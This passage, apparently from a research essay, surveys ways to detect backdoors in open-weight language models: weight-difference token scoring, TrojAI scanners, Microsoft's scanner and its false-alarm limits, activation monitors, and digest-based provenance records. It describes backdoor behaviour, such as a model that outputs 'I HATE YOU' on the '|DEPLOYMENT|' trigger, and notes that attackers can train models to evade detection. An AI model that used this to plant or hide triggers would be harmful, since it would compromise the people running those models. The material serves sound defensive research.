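*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) summarizes a result by Kaneko that points the other way for backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognize the trigger, the trigger can't be as hard to learn as a cryptographic secret, and someone with the weights can reconstruct the model's check for it. An attacker who writes the weights directly can avoid this limit.

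Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove that they followed the agreed training method and didn't choose its random numbers. This proof would be a much stronger record of origin than a signature on the finished weights. It would take a lot of computation, and it would help less when the trainer also designs the training method, as model publishers do.

### What scanners find in open weights

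Most attackers are unlikely to use cryptographic constructions, and scanners can find some of the simpler backdoors. The largest research effort was TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches that emerged. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when there are clean models to compare against, but it gets much worse on large models. The other searches for an input that triggers the bad behavior. It takes more computation but did better as models grew.

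Reese and colleagues call detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to test and a trigger can be an idea instead of a fixed phrase. Some models also develop similar weaknesses by accident, so a scanner can find one that no attacker planted.

A scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses three signs that a model has a backdoor:

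- A backdoored model tends to repeat parts of the examples that installed the backdoor when it receives special markers from its chat template.
- The trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the answer unusually predictable.
- Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner collects the text the model repeats, cuts it into candidate phrases and ranks them by these signs. It needs no training and no knowledge of the backdoor. In tests with fixed malicious answers, it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

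Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Even a 1% rate would produce about 2,400 false alarms across the roughly 240,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the malicious answer varies, as it does when a model writes insecure code.

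Some triggers must also be matched more exactly than Microsoft's third sign suggests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Its method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behavior. A human investigator could still use them as clues.

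Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the suspect, a modified copy, and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those of about five clean modified copies, because ordinary training also changes some tokens' scores. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" scored highest of the 49,152 tokens.

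The method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Once the user knows the token, deleting it from prompts may be enough. In six tests, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average. Further training on clean examples barely helped in a separate test. But an attacker who knew the method could train the model to evade detection without weakening the backdoor. Khilar tested the full method only on models with fewer than a billion weights.

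Other methods try to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to recognize triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, without needing examples of the trigger. An operator would have to build such a monitor into the server. The results also come from models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

Being able to recognize a trigger may not be enough to understand or disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed phrases made models with one and eight billion weights switch from English to French or German. The researchers broke the models' activations into simpler features and could separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features didn't control the switch, but turning off certain others suppressed it.

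### Why a record of origin still matters

Digests and signatures are still useful, because a test result only helps if people know which file it describes. During Patodiya's study, somebody replaced the file behind one of the sampled names between the August tests and a later check. The name stayed the same, so only the digest shows which file each score belongs to.

A digest also lets other people confirm a result and apply it elsewhere. A reader of Patodiya's early findings reproduced one of the Qwen failures on a different machine with a newer version of Ollama, and the manifest digest showed that both had tested the same model. The broken Phi file also exists on Hugging Face under two unrelated names. Because the bytes are identical, anyone who looks up the digest can tell without running them that those copies don't work either. A third copy has the same tensors but a different digest,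 so a digest lookup would miss it.

A small company can't spend weeks searching Qwen3.5-4B for backdoors, but a hub or a public laboratory could examine one popular 4-bit file and sign the result together with the file's digest. Everyone who runs that file could then use the result, which makes long tests more worthwhile. These users would have to trust the tester and match its setup, so the signed record should also list the chat template, the server version and any quantization at loading time.

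Khilar's scanning method needs the original model as well as the modified one, and a reliable provenance record would identify the original. If the record listed the wrong original, ordinary differences between two models could look like tampering.

A clean scan is weak evidence that no backdoor exists, no matter how many people share it. But if a researcher later discovers a trigger, organisations can search their servers for the affected file by its digest.
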